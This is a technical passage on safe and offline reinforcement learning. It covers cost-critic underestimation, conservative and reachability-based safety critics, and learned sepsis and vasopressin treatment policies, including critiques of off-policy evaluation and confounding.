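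Munos's coefficients take the worst case over all sequences of policies, because nobody knows beforehand which greedy policies training will produce. The coefficients tend to be small when actions have widely scattered outcomes, since every policy then visits much the same states. When each action has a certain outcome, a policy can steer to a single state, and some versions of the coefficient grow with the number of states.

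In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári reduced this dependence by replacing the maximum ratio with its root mean square over the data. Suppose the data cover 1,000 states evenly and a policy eventually spends all its time in one. The maximum ratio is 1,000, but the root mean square is about 32. The corresponding factors in their bounds on the lost return are the square roots of these numbers, about 32 and 6. The root mean square is still infinite if the policy reaches a state missing from the data.

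Their bounds also give more weight to errors made in later rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error made 100 rounds before the end has about 0.37 times the weight of one made in the last round. They therefore suggest using more data or a more powerful approximator in later rounds.

Taking the worst case over all policies is arguably too strict. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between a good action that is common in the data and a bad one that is rare. A good policy should be easy to find, but the standard theory requires a huge coefficient to allow for policies that choose the bad action. Over many steps, the coefficient can grow exponentially. If the recorded agents chose at random between two actions for 20 steps, a policy that follows one particular sequence is about a million times as likely to complete it as the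 agents were. BCQ, CQL and similar methods are meant to work without coverage of bad policies.

### What offline data cannot provide

Better algorithms cannot eliminate the need for coverage. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that without some limit on the coverage coefficient, no method can learn efficiently from a fixed set of records, even if the data are otherwise benign.

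For example, suppose 20 successive choices between left and right lead to one of 1,048,576 endings, only one of which has a reward. In 10,000 random episodes, the chance of finding the reward is about 1%. If no episode finds it, the records contain no information about which of the untried endings has it, so an algorithm can only guess. Each further choice doubles the number of episodes needed for the same chance of finding it. Fujimoto and colleagues cite several later results in which the number of transitions needed without data from the target policy also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

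The theorems describe worst cases, and many real tasks have structure that a network can exploit. For example, records of drivers braking at one junction provide some information about braking at another. But the theorems mean that any guarantee for an offline policy requires an assumption about coverage or structure, and a low loss on the records cannot verify that assumption.

Recent work on safe treatment makes such assumptions explicit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as a patient doing worse than they would have under a reference treatment. Its method estimates the chance of harm, subtracts a penalty for it from the recorded outcome, and learns action values by repeated fitting. The paper bounds how much penalised return the learned policy loses (its regret) and how much more harm it causes, compared with the best policy under the same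 penalty.

The bound on regret requires the estimates to be linear in a set of features. It also requires every target built from such estimates to be linear in those features, a condition called completeness, which fails in the one-weight example that diverged earlier. Finally, the data must cover every direction in the feature space, with coverage of at least $\lambda_0$ in the least covered direction. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\lambda_0$. If each state and action at the junction has its own feature, $\lambda_0$ is zero because no record contains a swerve, so the theorem gives no bound.

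Even a small regret does not by itself limit harm. Two treatments may have almost the same penalised value, one with better average outcomes and the other with less harm, so a tiny value error can exchange one for the other. Li and colleagues therefore assume that small action gaps are rare: the share of states with a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $C_\Delta t^{\alpha}$. If $R$ is the bound on regret, the excess harm, as a discounted total of harm probabilities, is then at most

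$$\frac{2\,(C_\Delta+1)}{1-\gamma}\,\big((1-\gamma)R\big)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_\Delta = \alpha = 1$, a regret of 1 allows excess harm of up to 40, on a scale where certain harm at every step would total 100. Lowering the limit on excess harm to 4 would require a regret of 0.01.

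## Learned cost estimates that decide which actions are safe

Most of the examples so far have counted harm as a large negative reward. Many designers instead record harm separately, as a cost, and limit its total. They look for the policy with the highest expected return $J_R$ among those whose expected total cost $J_C$ is at most $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

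An agent in a constrained Markov decision process isn't given the expected cost in advance, so it learns to estimate that cost much as it learns action values. A safety critic, or cost critic, is a learned function $Q_C(s,a)$ that estimates the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is usually trained on bootstrapped targets.

Suppose a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain failure 100 steps ahead has a cost value of only 0.37, so a rule that permits every action with a cost value below 0.4 would permit an action that leads to this failure.

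During training, many methods subtract $w$ times the cost from the reward. They raise the weight $w$ while the expected cost is above the limit $d$ and lower it otherwise. If the critic underestimates the cost, $w$ shrinks and the policy trades safety for reward. While the agent is running, a critic can also reject actions with a high estimated risk or hand control to a backup policy.

### How noise hides danger

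The safest action is the one with the lowest cost, so the Q-learning target for costs is $c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$. Taking the minimum reverses the direction of maximization bias, so the lowest estimate is too low on average and the agent underestimates danger.

Suppose a vehicle may enter a lane only if the chance of failure there is at most 0.10. Once in the lane, it has two actions, each with a true risk of 0.12. The estimates of these risks have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and there is no discounting. The table shows the estimated risk of entering the lane when the target uses the lower of the two estimates.

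| Estimate used for each action | Average estimated risk | Chance that it is below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.092 | 57% |
| Lower of two critics | 0.069 | 82% |
| Higher of two critics | 0.125 | 22% |

With one critic, the average cost estimate is within the limit even though the true costs of both actions exceed it. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates protects against overestimating rewards, but it makes the underestimation of costs worse. Taking the higher estimate is more cautious for costs, but it helps only if the critics' errors differ.

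A gate can also let dangerous actions through even when the target contains no minimum. A single unbiased estimate of a 0.12 risk falls below 0.10 about 34% of the time. If the gate keeps drawing proposals until one passes, at least one of ten proposals with this risk and independent errors will pass more than 98% of the time.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias in two standard methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts how far each update can move the policy and maximizes reward while keeping the predicted cost within the cost limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts the weight $w$ according to the current violation, its accumulated total and how fast it is growing. They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost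 of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In both methods, the estimates were consistently well below the true costs across several environments.

Their explanation is that a policy violating the limit moves towards actions with low estimated costs, and so towards actions whose costs the critic underestimates. The measurements do not show that this is the cause. In the algorithm they list, the critic estimates state values under the current policy, and its target does not take a minimum over actions. A critic whose estimates start near zero and that learns slowly would also underestimate costs.

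Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of states where the previous policy incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

$$c_I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{0.001}{l_i^2 + 0.001}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the distance from the current state to the $i$-th nearest state in the memory, after a random projection has compressed both. If all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, $c_I$ is 3.16. If they are all at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and if they are all at a distance of 1, it is 0.10. The algorithm then normalises these numbers.

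The critic's target becomes $c + \beta c_I + \gamma Q_C(s',a')$. After each update, the algorithm adjusts the weight $\beta$ by

$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\Big(\gamma^n\Big(\beta_n - \frac{\alpha\, e_n}{c_I}\Big),\, 0\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $e_n$ is the estimate minus the true value, which in practice means minus the discounted cost along sampled episodes. An estimate that is too low makes $e_n$ negative and pushes $\beta$ up. The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the extra cost fade out. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.007 at the five-hundredth, so the rule can hardly respond to a danger that the critic begins to underestimate late in training.

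The convergence proof depends on this fading. It also assumes a finite problem, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, suitable learning rates, costs with finite variance and infinitely many samples of every pair. Those pairs include the dangerous ones, so an agent would have to cause harm repeatedly to meet the last condition. The theorem shows that the correction does not prevent a table of estimates from converging, but it does not show that a network's estimates are accurate during training.

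Gao and colleagues also bound the cost of the policy after one update:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$I$ is the expected discounted total of the extra cost $\beta c_I$, and $\varphi$ limits how far the policy may move. $A$ is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. CPO has the same bound without $I$, so the advantage of MICE disappears as the extra cost fades.

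The experiments used $\varphi = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the last term $1{,}400A$. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. With a limit of 25 and a small $I$, the bound is then informative only if $A$ is below about 0.054. The derivation also uses the old policy's true costs, whereas the algorithm must use the critic's estimates. The bound therefore accounts for the change in policy but not for the underestimation that MICE is meant to correct.

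The evidence for MICE comes mainly from experiments on eight simulated tasks, with six random seeds, ten million training steps and a cost limit of 25. In four tasks, a simple robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards or drive in circles without crossing a boundary. In the other four, robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. MICE greatly reduced violations on the navigation tasks and stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the running tasks. Its rewards were generally similar to or higher than those of the other methods, except where another method got more reward by exceeding the cost limit. The gap between estimated and true costs also approached zero.

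Adding a constant to the cost estimates worked less well than adding MICE's memory-based cost. Rewards fell with constants of 3, 5 and 15, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. In two tasks, the researchers also tried taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates. This reduced underestimation, but by less than MICE did, which they attribute to correlated errors in the two networks.

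The memory contains only dangers the agent has already met. No recorded driver swerved at the junction, so the memory would have no crash to store and would add nothing to the estimated cost of swerving. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, but those records would have to include the relevant accidents.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

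Other methods raise cost estimates where the evidence is weak. The conservative safety critics that Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020 use CQL's penalty with its sign reversed. When estimates are stored in a table, this penalty raises a cost estimate by the amount that CQL would subtract from a reward estimate. With a penalty weight of $\omega = 0.01$, a target risk of 0.05 becomes an estimate of 0.14 if the policy always takes an action that makes up 10% of the records. Like CQL's penalty, this one applies to unfamiliar actions whether or not they are dangerous. Lim and colleagues point out that safety critics need examples of unsafe transitions to estimate the danger itself.

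Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL; Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains several cost critics and adds a margin to their cost estimate that grows with their disagreement. It combines this cautious estimate with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimization. In *COP-Q*, Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods can become too cautious when they handle cost and reward separately. If the critics that predict the highest cost also tend to predict the highest reward, few of them predict both high cost and low reward, which is the combination these methods assume.

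COP-Q therefore trains three networks that each predict both values, and measures how their predictions vary together. Suppose the safety signal is a reward for staying upright and has the same weight as the other rewards. If $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the safety and reward predictions and $\rho$ is their correlation, COP-Q lowers the average predictions by

$$\frac{k\sigma_c}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k\sigma_r}{\sqrt{2}}\Big(\rho + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\Big)$$

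where $k$ sets the size of the margin. The safety margin doesn't depend on the correlation. The reward margin shrinks when the correlation is negative, and at −0.41, the average for the simulated humanoid, it is half as large as with no correlation.

Li and colleagues counted falls in 1,000 test episodes for policies trained with ten random seeds. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
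|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics, lower estimate of each value | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Joint critics, lower estimate of each value | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Joint critics, lower estimated total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The difference is large for the humanoid and small or absent for the ant, but the "safety" signal in this test also rewarded forward speed. When the researchers used only the yes-or-no signal for staying upright, COP-Q was no safer than separate critics, and its training was unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. With that signal, the networks' safety predictions hardly differ, so small errors in measuring how they vary can distort the margins. This is a serious limitation because many safety problems involve rare yes-or-no failures.

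For tasks with a cost limit, COP-Q's formula adds a margin of $k\sigma_c\, w/\sqrt{1+w^2}$ to the average cost estimate. The margin vanishes when $w$ is zero, so a cost estimate low enough to drive $w$ to zero would also remove the protection against underestimation. Li and colleagues also use the augmented Lagrangian method from CAL to counter underestimated costs in these tasks. All such margins depend on disagreement between networks, so they miss errors that the networks share.

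### Learning from behaviour assumed to be safe

Safe-support Q-learning, which keeps the learned policy close to a behaviour policy assumed to be safe, has no separate cost critic. Its target is

$$r + \gamma\tau \ln \sum_{a'} b(a'|s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}$$

where $b$ is the behaviour policy mixed with a small share of random choice. The learned policy takes each action with probability proportional to $b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. A large $\tau$ keeps it close to the behaviour policy, and a small one lets high value estimates dominate.

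Suppose that at the junction $b$ gives swerving a probability of 0.5% because every recorded driver braked. With $\tau = 1$, the target for the shortcut is 6.2, less than the 7.2 for the long way. But a vehicle that reached B for another reason would still swerve 85% of the time, because the estimate of +12 outweighs the low probability. With $\tau = 5$, it would swerve 2% of the time. The protection depends on $\tau$ being large relative to the value errors, and nobody knows how large those errors are.

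Lim and colleagues used five random seeds to test the method on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes, and CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. On FrozenLake, it improved on the behaviour policy and learned faster than ordinary Q-learning did from the same behaviour. On CartPole, its value estimates were close to the actual returns in four of six settings. In the other two, the policy learned from data approximated the behaviour policy poorly, and the method was overly cautious and earned low returns.

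*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps costs separate from rewards and gives them priority. It learns from fixed records in two phases, both based on IQL. The first phase trains a policy network to reduce cost, and the second adjusts the same network to raise reward, with a penalty for cost. The cost critic uses IQL's asymmetric loss to deliberately bias its estimates towards high costs.

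With probability at least $1-\varrho$, their theorem limits the expected cost of the policy from the first phase to

$$J_C \le d + K\,\frac{c_m\sqrt{C\,\big(PL\log P + \log(1/\varrho)\big)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of recorded transitions, $P$ the number of weights in the network, $L$ its number of layers, $c_m$ the largest cost of a single step and $K$ an unspecified constant. The coverage coefficient $C$ must be finite for every policy considered. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true cost values, that these values vary smoothly with the action, and that the learned policy stays close to the behaviour policy.

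Even with perfect coverage ($C = 1$), the bound can be too loose to be useful. For a three-layer network with 10,000 weights, a million transitions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_m = 1$ and $K = 1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 5,300, although the total cost can never be above 100. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 would take about 28 trillion transitions.

The proof also has a gap. It uses the average squared error over the data, multiplied by $C$, as a bound on the squared error at every state and action, but coverage bounds only the average error along a policy's path. The cost bound also applies to the policy before the second phase changes it, and Yang and colleagues assume that the cost penalty preserves what the first phase learned. On simulated robot and driving tasks, they report fewer violations than other constrained offline methods, but the theorem does not guarantee that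 result for the final policy.

### Values for the worst future moment

Reachability methods track the worst moment ahead instead of a total, so minor scratches cannot add up to the equivalent of a crash. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety signal that is positive when state $x$ violates a safety rule and negative otherwise. The safety value $V(x)$ of a policy is the highest signal it will ever meet from $x$ onwards. If the next state $x'$ is certain, the value satisfies

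$$V(x) = \max\{\ell(x),\, V(x')\}$$

A learner cannot rely on this equation alone, because it has many wrong solutions. For example, if the signal never exceeds 1, setting $V$ to 7 everywhere satisfies the equation, so bootstrapped updates would never correct the error.

Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version in 2019, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, give for a fixed policy as

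$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \max\{\ell(x),\, V(x')\}$$

This is the value if the episode might end after any step with probability $1-\gamma$. Each exact round of updates now multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution, but it understates distant danger. Suppose the signal is −1 until an unavoidable collision $k$ steps ahead, where it peaks at +1. The true safety value is +1 throughout, but the discounted value is $2\gamma^k - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative when the collision is at least 69 steps away, so the state is wrongly classed as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same error occurs from seven steps away. Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 during training reduces the bias but slows the correction of errors.

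λ-Reachability uses longer targets. It draws a random number of steps $n$, with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and takes the highest signal over those $n$ steps. With probability $\delta^n$, it also includes the estimated value of the state that follows. For $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$, each exact round roughly halves the largest error, whereas the one-step version with $\gamma = 0.99$ removes only 1% of it.

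Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting value never exceeds the true one and approaches it as $\lambda$ approaches 1. For smaller $\lambda$, it can still understate danger. In the collision example, with $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$, the value is $2(0.99)^k(1+0.01k) - 1$, which indicates safety at 167 or more steps from the collision, instead of 69 or more.

The table compares critics trained to predict a humanoid robot's falls and collisions under a fixed policy. It shows what percentage of the states leading up to a violation each critic rated as safe. The critic in the last column was fitted directly to a Monte Carlo target, the worst signal in the rest of each episode.

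| Task | One-step discounted | λ-Reachability | Full episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.31 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.68 | 6.49 | 2.71 |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.47 | 6.12 | 2.05 |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45.21 | 20.31 | 19.92 |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.20 | 30.54 | 23.21 |

The one-step critic missed about half or more of the dangerous states in most of these tests. Discounting may explain only part of this, because training lasted 2,000 gradient steps and one-step targets spread information slowly. The simulated episodes also ended soon enough to provide complete labels, assuming that a robot that was safe at the end would stay safe. On the real robot, even λ-Reachability missed between a fifth and a third of the dangerous states, so its success in simulation is poor evidence about its error rate on hardware.

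### Interventions and the cost of caution

A short, fixed prediction window avoids bootstrapping. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, label each state by whether a four-legged robot's episode ended early within the next $H$ steps, for instance because the robot fell. Several networks learn to predict these labels, and the most pessimistic predictions determine the safety estimate. A separate memory of unsafe examples keeps rare failures in the training data as the policy improves.

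If an action would lower predicted safety too much, the system changes it by

$$\frac{g}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/s}\; v$$

where $v$ is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, $g$ is the shortfall, $\sigma$ measures the networks' disagreement and $s$ penalises leaving part of the shortfall uncorrected. Greater disagreement makes the correction smaller for the same shortfall. With $\lVert v\rVert = 1$ and $\sigma^2/s = 1$, the system makes only half the correction. This avoids large changes based on unreliable predictions, but it also weakens the intervention in unfamiliar situations.

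In simulations with noisy actions and sudden pushes, the method succeeded more often than the same learning algorithm did with no safety critic or with a learned one-step filter. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which lowered returns and sometimes success rates.

Other systems hand control to a recovery policy, either when a critic's risk estimate crosses a threshold or when the robot leaves a region the designer considers safe. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. In three simulated robot tasks, it reduced falls during training by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with a standard algorithm. On Ant, 8.7% of interventions still ended in a fall. If a critic detected 95% of dangerous situations, recovery failed 8.7% of the time, and every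 undetected situation ended in a fall, about 13% of dangerous situations would end in a fall.

A more cautious gate also blocks more safe actions. With the limit of 0.10 and the noise from the lane example, a single critic approves an unsafe action with a true risk of 0.12 about 34% of the time and a safe action with a true risk of 0.08 about 66% of the time. Requiring two independent critics to approve lowers these rates to 12% and 43%.

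In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, CAL and a similar method had almost no cost, though the limit was 10 per episode, and their returns were much lower than COP-Q's. Such excessive caution can persist because an agent that avoids an action whose cost it overestimates collects no evidence to correct the estimate. Pessimism about every value also doesn't always make a robot safer. The humanoids trained with the lower estimate of both safety and reward learned so poorly that they fell in more than 900 of 1,000 test episodes.

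## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

In intensive care, an agent cannot correct its value estimates by testing doses on patients, so researchers train it on the records of past patients. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can cause fluid to build up in the lungs or strain the heart. Doctors disagree about the right doses, so the records contain a wide range of choices.

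### From records to a decision problem

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a deep Q-network on 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and represented the state at each step with 48 numbers, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels: zero, and the four quartiles of the non-zero doses that doctors had given. This made 25 possible actions.

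The final reward was +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. Smaller rewards at each step depended on blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. If $\Delta$ is the change over a step, the reward was

$$-0.125\,\Delta_{\text{SOFA}} - 2\tanh(\Delta_{\text{lactate}})$$

with a further −0.025 if the SOFA score stayed the same above zero. With these weights, a rise of 1 unit in lactate costs 1.52, as much as a rise of 12 points in the SOFA score.

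The network was a dueling double DQN. A dueling network computes one number for the patient's condition and another for the advantage of each action, then combines them into action values. The team clipped the target network's outputs to the range −20 to 20. The training target could use the estimated value of any of the 25 actions, including those that doctors had rarely or never chosen for similar patients.

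For patients with SOFA scores up to 15, the learned policy used vasopressors about as sparingly as the doctors did. For sicker patients the two differed, which Raghu and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. They advise against relying on the model for these patients.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a possible explanation for dangerous advice in severe cases: common treatments have consistently low rewards in these cases, while rare ones may have high but noisy estimates. Suppose 40% of the sickest patients survive whatever the treatment, and the records contain ten rare treatments with five patients each. The chance that at least one rare treatment shows four or five survivors is about 60%. A learner that picks the highest estimate would then choose that treatment over the usual one, even if the usual one's estimate came from a thousand patients.

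### Design choices that change the doses

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how much a learned treatment policy depends on design choices that could reasonably go either way. They trained dueling double DQNs on records from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, varying one part of the design at a time. Their baseline used hourly steps, included past doses in the state, and rewarded hourly improvement in the patient's predicted odds of surviving 30 days. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, compressed each patient's history into the state.

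The table shows how often each policy gave any dose of each drug, as a percentage of time steps.

| Policy | Any vasopressor | Any fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, hourly steps | 16 | 40 |
| Baseline network | 60 | 32 |
| A similar encoder (GRU) instead of the LSTM | 77 | 39 |
| Baseline without past doses | 100 | 100 |
| Doctors, four-hour steps | 26 | 49 |
| Baseline with four-hour steps | 71 | 68 |

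The choice of reward also affected dosing. With one long-term reward, based on survival time and the final SOFA score, the policy gave the highest fluid dose at 40% of steps, compared with 13% for the baseline.

The policy varied even with the random seed. Across repeated runs of the baseline, the share of steps with a vasopressor ranged from 52% to 73%, and the share with the highest dose from 8% to 23%. These policies had similar estimated values, so the estimates were no basis for choosing among them.

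There is a plausible explanation for the effect of removing past doses. Suppose extra fluid is worth +1 for patients who have had little and −3 for patients who have had too much. Doctors know this and give 90% of fluid doses to the first group. If the state does not include past fluids, the two groups look alike, and the average effect among treated patients is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3 = +0.6$. The policy then gives fluid to everyone at every step, although each dose moves more patients into the second group. Lu and colleagues point out that all three earlier DQN studies of sepsis left out past treatment.

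The experiment measures how sensitive the policy is, not which version treats patients best. But some of the networks' advice was medically suspect. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the networks recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors gave them. For the sickest patients, they rarely recommended the highest doses, which doctors commonly gave.

### Confounding

A confounder is a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the state omits it, the learner may attribute its effect to the treatment. Suppose a drug raises survival from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones, and the two groups are equally large. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Survival is then 54% among treated patients and 76% among untreated ones, so a learner without data on severity would value the drug far below no treatment,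 however many records it trained on.

Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues (2025) used Q-learning without bootstrapping in *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment*. Their system is for treating *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause ulcers and cancer. They treated each prescription as a single decision and dropped the next-state term from the Q-learning target, which is therefore +1 if the treatment eradicates the bacterium and −1 if it does not. They also kept only the 23 treatments with at least 500 examples each.

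The doctor's prescription matched the system's recommendation for 2,988 of 38,049 patients. Treatment succeeded for 94.1% of those patients and 88.1% of the rest. The difference may reflect better treatment, but the two groups of patients may also have differed. The patient's region was one of the strongest predictors of what the system recommended, and regions can differ in antibiotic resistance and medical practice. The recommendations were also unstable for 19% of patients, for whom no category of treatment won a majority across 50 retrained models.

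This system's values can be wrong even without bootstrapping or confounding. Higgins and colleagues give their loss function as a smooth one that limits the influence of large errors. If a treatment succeeds with probability $p$ above one half, this loss is lowest at

$$Q = 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}$$

instead of at the average reward, $2p-1$. With the overall success rate of 88.6%, $Q$ is 0.87 and the average reward is 0.77. Anyone who read 0.87 as an average reward would infer a success rate of 93.5%. The ranking of treatments is unaffected, because $Q$ still rises with $p$.

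### Scoring a new policy on old records

Researchers would like to know how patients would fare under a new policy before anyone uses it. Estimating this from records of other people's decisions is called off-policy evaluation. A common method is importance sampling, which here gives each patient's whole record the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the doctors' policy. Weighted importance sampling then averages the recorded returns $G$ as $\sum wG / \sum w$.

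If the new policy always chooses the same dose in a given state, a patient's record gets a weight of zero when the doctor chose a different dose even once. Suppose a test set has 3,417 patients with 14 decisions each, about the size of one used in sepsis research. The table shows how many records would have a nonzero weight if the doctors' doses matched the new policy's with the same probability at every step.

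| Agreement at each step | Chance of agreement at all 14 | Expected records left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.7% | 23 |
| 80% | 4.4% | 150 |
| 90% | 23% | 782 |

At 70% agreement, each remaining record has a weight of about 147, and the estimate depends on 23 patients. One more death among them would lower estimated survival by more than 4 percentage points. If true survival were 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 points either way.

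The probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are estimates. If a model of the doctors' behaviour overestimates each probability by 10%, the weight for a 14-step record is too small by a factor of 3.8. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that is the same for every record, but not one that differs between mild and severe cases.

Doubly robust methods combine importance weights with a model's value estimates. Raghu and colleagues used one and estimated a higher value for their policy than for the doctors'. But they warn that the weights often went to zero because their policy was deterministic. The result then depended mainly on the model's value estimates, whose accuracy they could not guarantee.

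### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned a sepsis treatment policy over 750 patient states and the same kind of 25-action grid. It used a table and transition probabilities estimated from the records, not a deep network. The reward was +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out an odd published result, that a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions of the model.

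Weighted importance sampling can produce such a result. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis, and 95% of them survive with or without drugs. Doctors treat half of these mild cases and all 200 severe cases. Half of the severe cases survive, but all would die untreated. Overall survival is 86%. When the method evaluates a policy of never treating, every severe case gets a weight of zero because it received a drug. The estimate therefore uses only the 400 untreated mild cases and puts survival at 95%, when true survival under that policy would be 76%.

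Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the method had scored the no-drug policy on only the healthiest patients. They argued that this did not explain the AI Clinician's own score, because its policy gave more vasopressor than doctors did. The two policies do differ in this way, but the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice may still have been less sick than the rest.

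Jeter and colleagues also argued that four-hour steps obscure cause and effect. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can fall, clinicians can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record then shows the drug alongside a normal average pressure. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the model with hourly steps and showed one patient for whom it advised no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a smaller group of patients, and that one patient proves little. That objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the criticism of four-hour steps. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that such steps are coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

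The reply is more reassuring about rare actions. The AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that doctors had given relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but the share was 5% or less in the other 237.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that simulations with their model gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. Those simulations followed the doctors' policy, so they could not test the model's predictions for a policy that chooses differently. The team stressed that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses for patients.

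### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, the severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In a larger study with a narrower question, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records from 3,608 patients to train a model that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested the resulting rule, called OVISS, on other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

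*OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review for intensive-care doctors, reports that the algorithm was fitted Q-iteration, which bootstraps as a DQN does. The review adds that nothing penalised actions doctors had never taken in a given state. With only two actions, the danger is that the model recommends starting vasopressin in patients unlike any who received it.

The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, compared with 31% in practice, and would have started it at lower norepinephrine doses and SOFA scores. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when an hour's treatment matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The rule also did better under weighted importance sampling.

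Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 started it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line notes that when a rule differs this much from practice, few records are comparable, so those records carry large weights, which the researchers capped.

Confounding could also explain the association. The researchers adjusted for the measured differences between patients and calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unmeasured factor could account for the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would raise the upper end of the interval from 0.91 to 1. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could matter that much.

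The result also depended on the design. With $\gamma = 0.95$ instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. The result was also not significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had the same weight. The original reward subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 for each hour survived. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours and one who died after 44 would therefore score the same on these two terms.

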